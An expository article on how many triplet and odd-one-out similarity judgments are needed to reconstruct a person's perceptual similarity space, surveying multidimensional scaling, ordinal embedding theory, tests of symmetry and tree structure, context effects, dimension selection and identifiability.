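# How many triplet judgments does it take to recover a person's similarity space?

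## What a triplet judgment is, and three things recovery can mean

In a triplet judgment, a person decides which of two things is more like a third, or which of three is the odd one out. Researchers use many such judgments to try to reconstruct the person's similarity space, a map on which each thing is a point and things that seem more alike to the person lie closer together. Psychologists have drawn such maps of colours, sounds, words and everyday objects since the 1950s, and computer scientists later took up the same problem, which they call ordinal embedding. Researchers now also use triplet judgments as a standard for evaluating artificial neural networks. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), for instance, compares how networks represent photographs with people's odd-one-out choices.

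Nobody has time to judge every possible set of three from more than a few dozen things, so a map of that many has to be built from a sample of answers. The number of answers needed depends on how many things there are, how complicated the map is, how consistently the person answers, and what the map is for.

### Two forms of question

The question "Is a mug more like a bowl or a glass?" is an anchored comparison, with the mug as the anchor. Someone who thinks of material will pick the bowl, and someone who thinks of drinking will pick the glass. Either answer is acceptable, and the choice shows what that person counts as similar.

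In an odd-one-out judgment, no item is the anchor. Given a mug, a glass and a hammer, the person picks the one least like the other two, so there are three possible answers. Most people would presumably pick the hammer, which makes the mug and the glass the closest pair. That answer implies two anchored comparisons: the mug is more like the glass than like the hammer, and the glass is more like the mug than like the hammer. It doesn't show whether the hammer is more like the mug or more like the glass. *Machine Learning for Psychophysical Scaling with Ordinal Comparisons* (Künstle, 2024) uses this conversion, which lets one algorithm handle both kinds of data.

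The conversion is convenient, but people may not treat the two questions as the same task. In 2022 Künstle and two colleagues reported at a conference that the odd-one-out format affects how consistently people answer and which criteria they use. Other similarity tasks differ more. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, each done by 100 online participants. For photographs of natural objects, tasks that measure response times mainly picked up visual features, sorting tasks mainly picked up meaning, and choice tasks picked up both. The differences were smaller for abstract shapes. So a map built from triplets of photographs may well differ from one built by having the same people sort them into piles.

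Similarity can also be defined from odd-one-out judgments, without a map. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together, taken across many different third images. This probability depends on which third images are used. People will almost always keep a mug and a bowl together when the third images are tools, but much less often when they are crockery.

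### Why ask for comparisons at all

The alternative is to have people rate the similarity of each pair, say from 1 to 7. This also seems to require fewer judgments, since 32 objects make only 496 pairs. But Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, recall an objection that the psychologist Roger Shepard raised in 1981: there may be an unknown response transformation between the sensation and the reported number. Two people with identical perceptions could use the scale differently, for example if only one of them saves the 7 for near-duplicates. Such a transformation does not affect a comparison as long as it keeps the order, because the same pair still seems closer.

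*A Psychophysics Paradigm for the Collection and Analysis of Similarity Judgments* (2022) also points out that ratings have limited resolution and drift over long sessions, because people cannot go back and revise earlier answers. Isolated ratings also cannot reveal whether the presence of other items changes the judgment. Ratings are still useful, and they tend to be reliable when averaged over many people. But a comparison records only the direction of a difference, not its size, so anyone who wants distances has to recover the sizes some other way.

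### From triads to non-metric scaling

The psychologist Warren Torgerson turned to triplets for a different reason. In *Multidimensional Scaling of Color in Normal and Color-Defective Subjects* (1950), Torgerson observed that traditional scaling methods presuppose that the researcher already knows the dimensions of the area under study. This works for loudness, but not where even the number of relevant dimensions is unknown. Torgerson proposed testing a "method of triads" on colour, where the right answer was already known. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Multidimensional Scaling* (Torgerson, 1951) reported that in a two-dimensional case the recovered dimensions agreed very well with the Munsell scales, a standard system that orders colours by hue, lightness and saturation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Multidimensional Successive Intervals* (Messick, 1956) again found a close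 match to the Munsell structure, this time with colours that varied in all three respects.

The method published in Torgerson's *Multidimensional Scaling* (1952) has three steps. The first uses the proportions of answers to repeated triads to calculate a "comparative distance" for every pair of items. This is the true distance minus an unknown constant, because comparisons reveal differences between distances but not a zero point. The second step estimates the constant. The third finds how many dimensions the resulting distances require and where each item lies along them.

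Earlier methods needed a fixed formula to turn data into distances. In *The Analysis of Proximities*, Shepard (1962), then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a computer program that assumed only that the data and the distances rise or fall together, by some unknown rule. The program moved points until the order of their distances matched the order of the data as nearly as possible. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard's recollection that the program first converged on 17 March 1961.

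Joseph Kruskal, a colleague at the same laboratory, turned the idea into a problem of statistical fit in 1964. Write δᵢⱼ for the observed dissimilarity of items i and j, dᵢⱼ for their distance on the map, and g for any function that preserves order. Kruskal's measure of misfit, called stress, comes in several versions; Haghiri and colleagues write it as

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\left(d_{ij} - g(\delta_{ij})\right)^2}{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}^2}$$

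The computer alternates between looking for the g that fits best while the points are fixed and moving the points to lower the stress while g is fixed. Without the denominator, the computer could make the numerator small by shrinking the whole map to a dot.

This non-metric scaling produces a map with real distances from ranks alone, but it needs the rank of every pair. Haghiri and colleagues calculate that if the ranks have to come from triplet questions, sorting the 105 pairs among 15 items takes about 700 questions, and sorting the pairs among 50 items takes about 12,570. Ordinal embedding algorithms skip the sorting and fit the points directly to whatever answers are available. For a two-dimensional map, Haghiri and colleagues estimate that these algorithms need roughly 120 questions for 15 items and 570 for 50.

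### The space, the distances and the link function

Suppose each of n items is represented by a point with d coordinates, x₁ for the first item, x₂ for the second, and so on. These points are the similarity space. An embedding is an algorithm's estimate of these points from the person's answers. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, use a table D whose entry Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between items i and j. A person who made no errors would always pick the item with the smaller entry.

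People are not that regular. Faced with the same three objects on two different days, they sometimes change their minds, mostly when the two options are about equally close to the anchor. A link function describes this. It converts the difference between two distances into the probability of an answer. With the logistic link, which Jain and colleagues use as their example, the probability that a person judges i to be more like j than like k is

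$$P(j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(D_{ij} - D_{ik})}$$

If the mug is at (0, 0), the bowl at (1, 0) and the glass at (1, 1), then the squared distance is 1 from mug to bowl and 2 from mug to glass. The person therefore picks the bowl with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the bowl and the glass were equally far from the mug, the probability would be 50%.

Doubling every coordinate raises the squared distances to 4 and 8 and the probability of picking the bowl to 98%, but it doesn't change the shape of the map. Under a logistic link, then, a larger overall space means the person answers more consistently.

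Künstle uses a different rule, from an algorithm called crowd kernel learning, which depends on the ratio of the distances: P(j) = Dᵢₖ / (Dᵢⱼ + Dᵢₖ). For the mug this gives 67%, and it still gives 67% after the doubling. The ratio rule suits cases where errors grow with the distances. In Künstle's example, a person who compares the distances between Paris, Berlin and Madrid will be off by kilometres, while one who compares the distances between landmarks within Paris will be off by metres. Researchers have to test which rule describes a given person, because assuming the wrong one will lead them to infer the wrong distances from that person's hesitation.

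### How many questions there are

In an anchored comparison, any of the n items can be the anchor, and any two of the remaining n − 1 can be the options. That gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 possible questions, or 14,880 for 32 items. There are a third as many odd-one-out questions, because each set of three items makes one odd-one-out question but three anchored comparisons, one for each choice of anchor.

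| Items | Pairs to rate | Odd-one-out questions | Anchored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 | 1,365 |
| 32 | 496 | 4,960 | 14,880 |
| 45 | 990 | 14,190 | 42,570 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 485,100 |
| 1,854 | 1,717,731 | 1,060,412,604 | 3,181,237,812 |

At four seconds an answer, the anchored comparisons for 32 items would take one person more than 16 hours. The last row matches the size of a well-known collection of object photographs, discussed in a later section. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the work with that collection, notes that going through every triplet would take more than a billion comparisons. At four seconds each, one person would need about 134 years of nonstop answering.

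Researchers can cover every triplet in a moderately sized set by dividing the questions among participants. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* split all 14,190 odd-one-out questions on 45 objects into 43 portions of 330 and gave each participant one portion. The data cover every triplet for the group, but only about 2% of them for any one participant.

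In the 2022 paradigm paper, by contrast, a few people each made many judgments. They saw a reference word surrounded by eight others and clicked the eight in order of similarity to it. Each ranking yields 28 anchored comparisons. For 37 words, 222 rankings covered 5,994 comparisons, about a quarter of the 23,310 possible. Each participant completed the whole set of rankings five times, over ten sessions of about an hour each. The comparisons within a ranking are not independent, though, because a single ordering produces all 28.

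A fraction of the 14,880 answers may well be enough, because 32 items on a two-dimensional map have only 64 coordinates, so the information in the answers must overlap heavily. Theory suggests that the number needed grows in proportion to d × n × ln(n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. That expression is about 222 here, but the constant that multiplies it matters a good deal in practice.

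### Three targets

How many judgments are enough depends on what the researcher wants to recover. The least demanding goal is to predict the person's next answers. To test this, the researcher sets some judgments aside, fits an embedding to the rest, and measures held-out accuracy, the share of the set-aside judgments that the embedding predicts correctly. A more ambitious goal is to recover the distances themselves, so that one can say that a ladle is twice as far from a bucket as from a tablespoon. The third is to find dimensions that somebody can name, such as size or edibility.

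Successful prediction does not prove that the distances are right, though people often assume it does. In the hypothetical example below, four utensils lie on a line in a person's similarity space, at the positions in the middle column. An algorithm returns the positions in the right-hand column.

| Item | Person's space | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Teaspoon | 0 | 0 |
| Tablespoon | 0.5 | 0.035 |
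| Ladle | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Bucket | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Four items allow 12 anchored comparisons, and the two columns agree on all of them. For example, in both columns the tablespoon is closest to the ladle, followed by the teaspoon and then the bucket. If the person answers without error, the embedding has a held-out accuracy of 100%. But it places the three smaller utensils within a tenth of the line, while in the person's own space they span more than two fifths. More questions about these four items would not reveal the mistake, because these 12 comparisons are the only ones possible.

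A person whose answers varied would be more informative. Suppose the logistic link holds, and we ask repeatedly whether a ladle is more like a tablespoon or a teaspoon. In the person's space the squared distances are 1 and 2.25, so the person would choose the tablespoon 78% of the time. In the embedding they are about 0.10 and 0.12, which would make it 51%. Both favour the tablespoon, but the different frequencies provide the missing information about the sizes of the distances. This is why Jain and colleagues need a known link function to recover the distances exactly, while their guarantees for prediction hold whatever the probabilities are.

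A map can also predict new answers poorly and still recover the positions well. Künstle simulated observers comparing shades of grey, so the true positions were known, and varied the noise and the number of answers. Noisy answers contradict one another, and no map can predict them all, so the error on new answers stayed high however good the map was. With moderate noise and enough data, the recovered positions were still accurate. The gap between the error on new answers and the error on the answers used for fitting was a better guide to the error in the positions. Across the simulated conditions, the average gap correlated at 0.97 with the average position error. Mediocre accuracy on new answers may therefore reflect an inconsistent person more than a bad map.

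Nameable dimensions are even harder to recover, because even perfect distances do not determine them. Suppose a map has weight and kitchen use as its axes, and a kettle scores 1 on each. If the map is rotated by 45 degrees, the kettle scores 1.41 on one axis and 0 on the other, and the first axis now mixes weight with kitchen use. The distances between items stay the same, and so do the predictions. Torgerson could check the colour dimensions against Munsell's, but everyday objects have no such reference. Calling an axis "edible" therefore requires a further assumption about dimensions, for example that no item has a negative score and most items score zero.

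## Whether a person's judgments fit any single space

Fitting a similarity space to a person's judgments assumes four things. Distances must be symmetric, so the mug is as far from the bowl as the bowl is from the mug. They must also obey the triangle inequality, so two things that are both very close to a third cannot be far from each other. A few dimensions must be enough, or the space would be no simpler than a list of all the pairs. Finally, the space must stay the same from one question to the next.

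The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected this picture in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) summarise his evidence in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, writing that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. For example, someone might find a sketch very like its sitter but the sitter less like the sketch, and the other things on the table might change how alike the mug and the bowl seemed.

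Robert Nosofsky defended the geometric view in 1986. Distances can account very well for people's judgments, Nosofsky showed, if each dimension may stretch or shrink to suit the context. With a weight wₘ for each dimension m, the squared distance between items i and j becomes

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{m} w_m \,(x_{im} - x_{jm})^2$$

Suppose a map has material and use as its axes, with the mug at (0, 0), the bowl at (0, 1) and the glass at (1, 0). With equal weights, the bowl and the glass are equally far from the mug. If the context raises the weight of material to 4, the glass's squared distance from the mug rises to 4, while the bowl's stays at 1. A context that stresses use makes the bowl farther from the mug than the glass is. The coordinates stay the same, but the researcher also has to estimate a set of weights for each context. Someone who fits a single map without weights gets a compromise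 between the contexts the questions created.

### Looking for circles

Fitting a map cannot test whether a person's judgments are symmetric, because the distances in any map are symmetric. In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) instead work directly from the answers. They use repeated anchored comparisons and assume only that a person picks the closer option more than half the time. The link function can otherwise take any form and can differ between questions.

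The mug, the bowl and the glass give three questions, one with each object as the anchor. A person might usually judge the mug to be more like the glass than like the bowl, the bowl more like the mug than like the glass, and the glass more like the bowl than like the mug. If distances are symmetric, mug–glass must then be shorter than mug–bowl, mug–bowl shorter than bowl–glass, and bowl–glass shorter than mug–glass, which is impossible. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles like this, so random answers would produce one a quarter of the time.

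Victor and colleagues applied the test to seven people, two of them co-authors. Four people ranked patches of black-and-white texture by similarity, and two of them also ranked photographs of faces. The other three people picked the odd one out of three discs that differed in brightness. Each experiment gave about 9,000 to 28,000 anchored comparisons per person, enough to cover every possible comparison five to seven times on average. The probability that a typical set of three items was consistent with symmetry was 75% before any data and usually above 90% afterward.

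This result supports fitting a similarity space, but it doesn't refute Tversky, because anchored comparisons cannot detect many kinds of asymmetry. Both options share the anchor, so anything that makes the anchor seem close to everything cancels out. Circles also wouldn't appear if a famous or prominent option always seemed closer by some fixed amount, since a symmetric distance can include that amount in both directions. Odd-one-out judgments have no anchor. So a person might well give asymmetric answers to "how similar is a to b?" and still give triplet judgments that fit a symmetric space. The test also misses circles of four or more items, which can occur even when every set of three passes.

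### Why some space always exists

A distance must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from the mug to the hammer by way of the glass cannot be shorter than going directly. If triplet judgments fit a symmetric table of dissimilarities, they can never show a violation of this rule. Suppose we replace each dissimilarity D between two different items with 1 + D/(D + 1), a transformation that Victor and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The values keep the same order, so the answers don't change. But every value now lies between 1 and 2, so any two add up to more than any third.

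Any consistent set of judgments also fits a map with ordinary straight-line distances, if the map can have enough dimensions. Chatziafratis and Indyk (2023), in *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors*, recall that n − 1 dimensions are enough for any consistent ordering of the distances among n items. For example, three items can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and slight changes can then put the edges in any order of length.

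Such a map explains nothing, because for 32 items it would have 31 dimensions and 992 coordinates, twice the number of pairs. A similarity space is a substantive claim about a person only if it has far fewer dimensions than items.

### Lines and trees

The order of the answers can rule out some low-dimensional shapes. Victor and colleagues test for two kinds of tree. In an ultrametric tree, which is a strict hierarchy, the distance between two items is the height of the branching point where they meet. If the mug and the glass meet at "drinking vessels" and the hammer joins them only at "household objects", the hammer is equally far from both. A person who is asked whether the hammer is more like the mug or the glass should therefore choose each half the time. No finite number of answers can prove that a probability is exactly 50%, so the researchers measure how closely the data fit such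 a hierarchy, compared with unstructured answers.

An additive tree is looser. Its branches can have any length, and the distance between two items is the length of the path along them. Points on a straight line are a special case, a tree with no side branches, so if no additive tree fits the answers, no one-dimensional scale fits them either, whatever the link function. Four items at the corners of a square, labelled A, B, C and D in order, would not fit an additive tree, because no tree can have C farthest from A while B and D are the farthest apart of the other three.

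For discs with the same surround, the answers were compatible with a single scale of brightness. When the set mixed black and white surrounds, the fit was worse and differed between the three observers, so for some people the surround may change more than how light a disc looks. The textures varied along two lines, according to how strongly neighbouring squares matched or differed across rows or down columns. Each line alone came close to fitting an additive tree. Sets made of two arms from different lines fitted less well, as expected if the arms meet at a sharp angle, making the direct distance between their tips shorter than the path along the arms.

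The faces showed that one collection can contain different structures. The full set of 24 photographs did not fit a strict hierarchy, but the eight photographs within each age group came closer to fitting one. Each group contained two pictures of each of four people, which is a small hierarchy.

These tests detect only large departures. In a simulation, Victor and colleagues placed 13 points along a line and bent it in the middle. When the line turned by 30 degrees, the additive-tree score was nearly the same as for a straight line. The score showed a clear misfit only when the line folded back until the angle between its halves was 30 degrees. A person's answers can therefore be compatible with one dimension even though their similarity space has two.

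### Same objects, different instructions

The assumption that the map stays fixed has the least support. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 695 students judge sets of three objects drawn from the same 190. Each student was asked to pick either the two most similar in appearance, the two most similar as concepts, or the two most likely to appear together in the real world. Three of the six groups saw photographs, and the other three saw only the objects' names.

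One of the demonstration trials used a parrot, a chick and a tractor. The chick goes with the parrot if the criterion is what kind of thing each is, and with the tractor if the criterion is where each is usually found, and no single set of distances can give both answers.

The researchers calculated how often people in each group kept each pair of objects together. Groups given the same instruction had similar results, whether they saw photographs or words, and the results differed more between groups given different instructions. In this experiment, the instruction affected people's judgments more than the form in which the objects appeared did.

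The instructions were forceful, though. Students worked through examples and got feedback on practice trials, and the researchers dropped those who failed most of the attention checks. The results show that people can compare the same objects in different ways on request, but not that they switch criteria without being told to. The usual odd-one-out task, however, specifies no criterion, so a person could judge one triplet by appearance and the next by function, and a map fitted to those answers would blend several spaces.

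Researchers can also use instructions to separate the spaces. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, one group of participants picked the odd one out while ignoring shape, and another judged the shapes of the same stimuli while ignoring object type.

### Putting the context into the model

Born and colleagues tried to predict how other images change a judgment. They used an existing dataset in which participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They turned each response into six odd-one-out questions, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected images. The rejected image was the correct answer, and the central image was the context.

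Their baseline was a context-blind model, which took features of the three images from a neural network, applied one learned transformation and compared the results. The context-sensitive model also used the central image c to calculate a matrix A_c, which changed how much each direction in the feature space counted:

$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^{\top} A_c \, x_j$$

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the transformed features of two images, and s is their similarity in that context. If A_c is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the context has no effect.

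In one example, the three images showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The context-blind model picked the dog, leaving two vehicles. With a deer as the context, the human choice was the canoe, leaving two pictures with animals, and the context-sensitive model also picked the canoe. The table below gives the accuracy on held-out trials for three networks already fine-tuned to match human similarity judgments. Guessing would give 33%.

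| Network | Context-blind model | Context-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Gains of nearly nine percentage points are large, but they do not show that people's similarity spaces change by that much. The central image was part of the question, because participants judged which of the other three were closest to it. A person with a fixed map could do that by comparing distances from the central image, but the context-blind model had no access to that image. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed map that rejects whichever of the three images lies farthest from the central one. Part of the gain comes simply from having the information needed to answer the question, but without that comparison it is unclear how much.

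Born and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their conversion. It assumes that the two chosen images resemble each other more than either resembles the rejected one, which the original task didn't require. They also note that their model can re-weight any direction in the feature space, while human attention seems to be restricted to particular dimensions. Their model is therefore more flexible than Nosofsky's proposal.

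### The cost of the wrong number of dimensions

Even with a fixed criterion and a stable context, a map with the wrong number of dimensions will mislead. Künstle illustrates this with old similarity ratings of coloured lights. In two dimensions, the hues form the familiar colour circle. A one-dimensional map has to cut the circle open, and it places orange far from red. A three-dimensional map gets the distances right but also places some colours higher than others, and these differences in height mean almost nothing.

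In the worst case, a map that fits a person's similarity judgments of n items needs about n/2 dimensions, or roughly 927 for 1,854 objects. Chatziafratis and Indyk prove this by counting. If a person ranks, for each item, all the others by similarity to it, there are at least (n − 1)! × (n − 2)! × … × 1! consistent sets of rankings, and the logarithm of this product grows like (n²/2) ln n. A map in d dimensions has n × d coordinates, and the number of different sets of rankings that such maps can produce has a logarithm of only about nd ln n. If d is less than about n/2, there are more consistent sets of rankings than the maps can produce. The gap between the two counts is so large that almost every consistent set needs about n/2 dimensions.

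Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, prove that using too few dimensions can reduce a map's accuracy to nearly that of placing the items at random along a line. For any D of at least 240, there are sets of anchored comparisons that some D-dimensional map reproduces perfectly, while every map with fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions gets barely more than half of them right. If "barely more than half" means at most ½ + ε, that fraction is proportional to ε².

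Their proof uses randomly chosen comparisons, each answered by the equivalent of a coin flip. With few enough comparisons, the answers are unlikely to contradict one another, and a map with D dimensions can fit them all. A map with far fewer dimensions is too constrained to fit them much better than chance. But the D-dimensional map that fits every answer would be useless for predicting new ones, because each answer is independent of the others.

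Answers that come from a real geometry are easier to fit with too few dimensions. Arvanitakis and colleagues also simulated 1,000 points on spheres in 128 to 1,024 dimensions and labelled a million comparisons by the true distances. Maps with about a twentieth of the true number of dimensions still matched roughly 72% of the comparisons.

Neither proof uses human answers, and there is good reason to expect people to be far from the worst case. The colours in Torgerson's and Messick's experiments needed only two or three dimensions because hue, lightness and saturation each affect many comparisons, whereas coin flips have no such common causes. But the theorems show that a convenient number of dimensions isn't guaranteed to capture most of a person's answers, so nobody can assume this without checking.

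### How researchers choose the number

Researchers using non-metric scaling traditionally plot the stress for maps with one, two, three or more dimensions and look for a bend in the curve, after which more dimensions help little. Others start with many dimensions and drop them until the explained variance falls below some threshold, or choose the number that best predicts held-out judgments. Künstle objects that choosing the bend or the threshold is partly subjective, and that none of these methods accounts for the randomness in people's answers and in the fitting algorithm.

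*Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* (Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann, 2022) proposes a statistical test instead. The researcher splits the judgments into ten parts, fits a map to nine of them, measures its accuracy on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Doing this ten times, reshuffling the judgments each time, gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions. The researcher then checks whether adding a dimension improves accuracy by more than chance would.

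An ordinary t-test would be far too optimistic here, because the 100 fits reuse the same judgments. The test therefore includes a correction. For k parts, r rounds and a gain in accuracy g,

$$t = \frac{\text{mean}(g)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{rk} + \frac{1}{k-1}} \cdot \text{sd}(g)}$$

Suppose a third dimension raises accuracy by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of two points. Without the term 1/(k − 1), t would be 5, well above the 1.66 needed for significance at the 5% level in a single test. With the term, t is about 1.4, which is too low. The procedure also uses a stricter threshold because it tests several dimensions in a row. It then chooses the smallest number of dimensions at which adding one more does not significantly improve accuracy.

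That number is best read as a lower bound, because a dimension that is real to the person may not raise accuracy enough to be counted if it affects only a few comparisons or if noisy answers obscure it.

The number of judgments to collect depends on the number of dimensions, which researchers learn only from the judgments, so in practice they guess the number of dimensions. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* assumed that samples of a single material would differ in only three to five meaningful ways. For 30 samples, the recommendation it followed called for 900 to 1,500 triplets, and the study used 1,218, a tenth of all possible anchored comparisons. If wood had needed ten dimensions, the same recommendation would have called for about 3,000.

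## Whether the answers determine the space

Even if a person's judgments fit a space with few dimensions and a researcher has collected the answer to every possible question, more than one map may fit those answers. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. It comes before the question of how many judgments are needed, because if two different maps predict the same answers to every question, repeating the questions cannot distinguish them.

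### What no answer can reveal

Some differences between maps never show. If we slide a whole map sideways, turn it, flip it over or enlarge it, whichever of two options was closer to the anchor stays closer. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, writes all of these changes as one formula:

$$f(x) = \lambda R(x) + b$$

Here x is an item's position, R is a rotation or reflection, λ is a positive number that rescales the map, and b is a shift. Mathematicians call this a similarity transformation, and they count two maps as the same if such a transformation turns one into the other. To compare two maps, researchers therefore look for the shift, rotation, reflection and rescaling that bring them closest together. They call the remaining mismatch the Procrustes error.

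A two-dimensional map of 32 items has 64 coordinates. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the map doesn't change the answers, which removes only four degrees of freedom (two for shift, one for rotation and one for scale) and leaves 60 numbers for the answers to determine.

### Three items on a line

With few items, error-free answers are consistent with a much wider range of arrangements. For example, three items on a line at 0, 1 and 3 allow three anchored comparisons. The item at 0 is closer to the one at 1 than to the one at 3, the item at 1 is closer to the one at 0, and the item at 3 is closer to the one at 1.

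If the third item moves from 3 to 100, all three answers stay the same, even though the second gap grows from twice the length of the first to 99 times its length. No similarity transformation turns one map into the other. The third item could be anywhere beyond 2, because the answers show only that the second item lies between the other two and is nearer to the first. An odd-one-out judgment about these items shows even less, since it implies only two of the three comparisons.

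A fourth item narrows the range considerably. The first two items stay at 0 and 1 to set the scale, and the new item is at 1.8. The item at 1 is closer to the new item than to the item at 0, so the new item must lie below 2. The new item is closer to the third item than to the item at 0, so the third item must be less than twice as far from 0 as the new one. The third item must therefore lie between 2 and 4.

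### Filling in a line

Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, use this kind of reasoning to derive a general bound. If the two end items are fixed at 0 and 1, any item closer to the right end than to the left must lie to the right of the midpoint in every map that fits the answers. If the items leave no large gaps, the first such item lies only just past the midpoint in the person's own space. It can then serve as an endpoint for dividing each half in the same way, and each further round of division adds a little error.

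Let α be a distance such that every place on the line has an item within α of it. Then any map that fits all the answers can be rescaled so that no item is out of place by more than

$$2\alpha\left(\log_2\tfrac{1}{\alpha} + \tfrac{3}{2}\right)$$

If neighbouring items are at most 2% of the line's length apart, which takes at least 51 items, α is 0.01 and the bound is about 16% of the line's length. If they are at most 0.2% apart, which takes at least 501 items, the bound falls to 2.3%.

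These bounds hold even for the worst arrangement of items, and Ellenberg and Jain prove that no guarantee of this kind can shrink much faster as α shrinks. The worst arrangements are those in which no item lies midway between two others, such as the positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14. Because these are whole numbers, the two distances in any comparison differ by at least 1, so each item could move by anything less than a quarter without changing any answer. Number theorists can build much larger sets like this with relatively small gaps.

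Large gaps between items leave more of the space undetermined. In another example from Ellenberg and Jain, half the items lie close to 0 and the other half close to 1. Moving the second cluster 1,000 units away changes none of the answers. They suggest imagining a list of colour and animal words. People will reliably judge red to be more like blue than like bird, but on a one-dimensional map their answers don't show how much farther away bird is. Doubling the width of one cluster wouldn't change the answers either, so they don't show whether the colours differ among themselves more than the animals do.

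### Why a filled space has only one shape

Shepard argued in 1966 that this freedom disappears if the items fill the whole space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) recounts his argument. On a plane, the items at a given distance from an anchor form a circle. Any other map that fits the answers must also place them at equal distances from the anchor, so it turns circles into circles.

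According to a theorem of classical geometry, only similarity transformations and inversions (possibly combined with a rigid movement) do this. An inversion turns a circle inside out, for instance by moving a point at distance r from the centre to distance 1/r. That swaps near and far, which would change the answers, so only similarity transformations are left. Shepard tacitly assumed that the other map also fills the whole space. As Arias-Castro and colleagues point out, this doesn't follow immediately from the answers matching.

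Arias-Castro's 2015 proof avoids that assumption and requires the items to fill only some region of the space. On a plane, the proof starts with two equilateral triangles that share an edge. Any other map that fits the answers keeps equal distances from an anchor equal, so both triangles stay equilateral. The centre of the shared edge is equally far from its two ends, and equally far from the two outer corners. Both equalities also hold in the other map, so the point must again lie halfway between the outer corners.

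The other map therefore keeps halfway points halfway. Repeating the step gives quarters, eighths and so on, so evenly spaced points on a straight line stay evenly spaced on a straight line. The map also can't be stretched in one direction, because two items equally far from an anchor in different directions would then no longer be equally far from it.

### From a filled region to a finite set

Real studies use a finite number of items. Since the 1960s, researchers had conjectured that a large finite set comes close to having only one map, and Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved it in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*. Their theorem assumes that the researcher can compare any two pairs, for example by asking whether a mug and a bowl are more alike than a hammer and a saw. Arias-Castro extended it to anchored comparisons, where the two pairs share an item.

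Both results rest on strong assumptions:

- The person's judgments fit a space exactly, and the researcher knows its number of dimensions.
- The researcher has the answer to every comparison, and none of the answers is wrong.
- The items lie in a bounded, connected region and fill it more and more densely as their number grows, until no hole of any size remains.

Under these conditions, every map that fits the answers converges to the person's space, up to a similarity transformation. For anchored comparisons, the guarantee on the largest error does not cover items in very narrow corners of the region.

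How fast the error shrinks as items are added depends on how well they cover the region. Let ε be the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest item. If the researcher can compare any two pairs, the largest error is at most proportional to ε. For anchored comparisons, in which the two pairs share an item, Arias-Castro could prove only a bound proportional to √ε. With n items in d dimensions, ε shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), so halving the √ε bound takes at least 4^d times as many items, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 in five.

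The √ε bound is probably too pessimistic. Ellenberg and Jain's result for a line is much better, though they left the best rate in higher dimensions open. They also prove that if n items each move at random by somewhat more than 1/n, the chance that every answer stays the same falls exponentially with n, because most items have two others at almost exactly the same distance and a small move is enough to change which is closer. But random movements are not the hardest to detect. They would also change answers about the colours and animals, even though one cluster can drift any distance without changing any answers if all its members move together.

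Arias-Castro shows that comparisons among near neighbours can be enough, which helps because people may find it odd to compare a mug with a trumpet and a lawnmower. With n items, each item's neighbourhood has to grow faster than √(n ln n), which is about 83 when n is 1,000. This result again requires comparisons between any two pairs within a neighbourhood.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the items fill the space. With items spaced a fifth of a side apart, 25 cover a square, but a five-dimensional cube takes 3,125 and a ten-dimensional one nearly ten million. These theorems therefore offer little assurance about a ten-dimensional map of any set of objects that a person could actually judge.

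### Gaps, clusters and curves

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, in two or more dimensions, the answers determine the space if the items densely fill a single patch, even if other items lie outside it. Each outlying item can be located from small neighbourhoods within the patch. Two items on opposite sides of a neighbourhood's centre are equally far from the outlier only if the line between them is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the outlier, so ties reveal the outlier's direction. A second neighbourhood gives another direction, and the outlier lies where the two lines cross.

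The colours and the animals can be moved farther apart without changing the answers because a line has only one direction. The theorem as stated includes one dimension, but its proof needs two lines that cross, and Ellenberg and Jain's clusters are a counterexample in that case. Even on a plane, a finite patch gives each direction only approximately. Two lines from the patch to a distant cluster are nearly parallel, so a small error in the direction of either one moves their crossing point a long way.

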